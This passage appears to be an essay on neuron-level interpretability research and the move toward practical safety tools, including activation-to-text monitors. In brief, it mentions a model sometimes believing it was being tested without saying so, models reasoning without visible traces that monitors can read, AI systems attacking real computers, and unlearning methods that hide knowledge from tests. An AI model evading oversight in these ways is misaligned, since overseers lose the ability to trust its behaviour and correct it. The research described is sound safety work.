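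*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay by Nick Cammarata, argues that this explanation was mostly wrong. Cammarata co-authored *Zoom In* and now believes that the example it used to introduce superposition was a misreading.

Cammarata examined neurons in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, treating each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. By this count, about 90% have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. Some apparent mixtures arise when a neuron's job gradually broadens. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

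Cammarata calls the essay informal and the audits preliminary, and says the 90% figure depends on what counts as one job. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, and whether those responses are part of the same job is partly a matter of taste.

Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Anthropic, 2026) examines what neurons contribute to the output, not only what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. Counting its inputs would give this neuron two functions, even though it adds the same thing in both cases.

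In the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. A neuron's output also kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

Cammarata and colleagues also tested whether descriptions of neurons could predict their activations. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, 2026) gave AI-written descriptions to a model, which distinguished text that activated a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This is better evidence than a plausible label, but the accuracy is less impressive when activations are rare. If it is 95% for both kinds of text and a neuron fires on one passage in 1,000, the model would raise about 50 false alarms for each correct detection.

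The researchers also acknowledge that some neurons have several unrelated roles, such as a neuron for Colorado with a rare second role involving tornadoes. A researcher who tested the description "Colorado" on ordinary text could easily miss the second role.

### What clean neurons would make easier to check

If neurons are natural units, researchers could check a model in pieces without a surrogate. They know each neuron's exact formula, so they could try to prove statements such as "if these five earlier neurons are off, this one stays below 0.1". They could then use each proved statement in the next proof, as hardware engineers do.

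But "one main job" describes a neuron's strong activations, and a proof has to cover the weak ones too. Tigges and colleagues studied a model that sends each token to a few of its many blocks of neurons, called experts. When they kept only the 320 strongest of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts in each layer, loss rose by 2.9%. A verifier would still have to show that the other 3,776 can't add up to something important. If each could shift a score by 0.001 and all pushed in the same direction, the total shift would be almost 3.8.

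Even if each neuron had one clear function, knowing those functions would not be enough for a readable explanation of the model. Every AND gate in a netlist has one function, but analysts still have to work out which gates form an adder. In a language model, they would have to find the equivalent groups among hundreds of thousands of neurons and also explain the attention heads.

### Complete explanations or useful tools

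Some of the largest research groups have stopped treating complete explanation as their main goal. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues reported in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team had moved from ambitious reverse engineering to solving specific safety problems and measuring the results. Anthropic's team announced a similar change a year later. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

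Lindsey writes that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, and that the need for practical tools has become more urgent. Developers often monitor a model by reading its written reasoning, but Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Anthropic also needs to investigate incidents such as AI systems attacking real computers, where it matters what the model was "thinking".

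The team sees more promise in tools that translate activations into text, and bases some of its production monitors on them. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents one such tool. One model describes an activation in words, and another tries to rebuild the activation from the description. This resembles decompiling a program and compiling the result.

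The comparison is imperfect because a programmer uses an existing compiler, while these two models train together. Training could lead them to use "red" to mean "dangerous" and still rebuild the activation accurately. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the training doesn't directly reward truthful explanations, so they confirmed their findings with independent methods. The tool helped them discover that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes believed it was in a test without saying so. Lindsey still considers such tools too unreliable to be the main safeguard.

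Supporters of this approach judge a partial explanation by how well it works on a stated task, compared with simpler methods. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap used neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than a keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons also helped show that most of the "unlearning" methods tested seemed to hide dangerous knowledge from the usual tests instead of removing it. This finding about mechanism is useful and didn't require a complete account of the model.

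The opposing argument is that average performance on a task reveals little about rare behaviour. By the 3/n rule, a monitor that catches all of 300 planted examples probably misses fewer than 1% of similar cases. The rule doesn't limit the miss rate for a kind of deception that nobody thought to plant. Barez, Wu and colleagues warn in their 2026 survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that safety guarantees based on incomplete understanding may fail unexpectedly. On this view, anyone who claims that a model never behaves in a certain way must show this for every input in a stated domain.

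The two views conflict less when people use explanations to find problems. If a partial explanation leads an auditor to a hidden behaviour, the auditor can confirm it by running the model, much as a programmer confirms a counterexample by running the program. If the auditor finds nothing, the model may still have a hidden behaviour. Only a guarantee over a domain could rule that out, but if every safety claim required one, developers could claim almost nothing about the safety of today's largest models.
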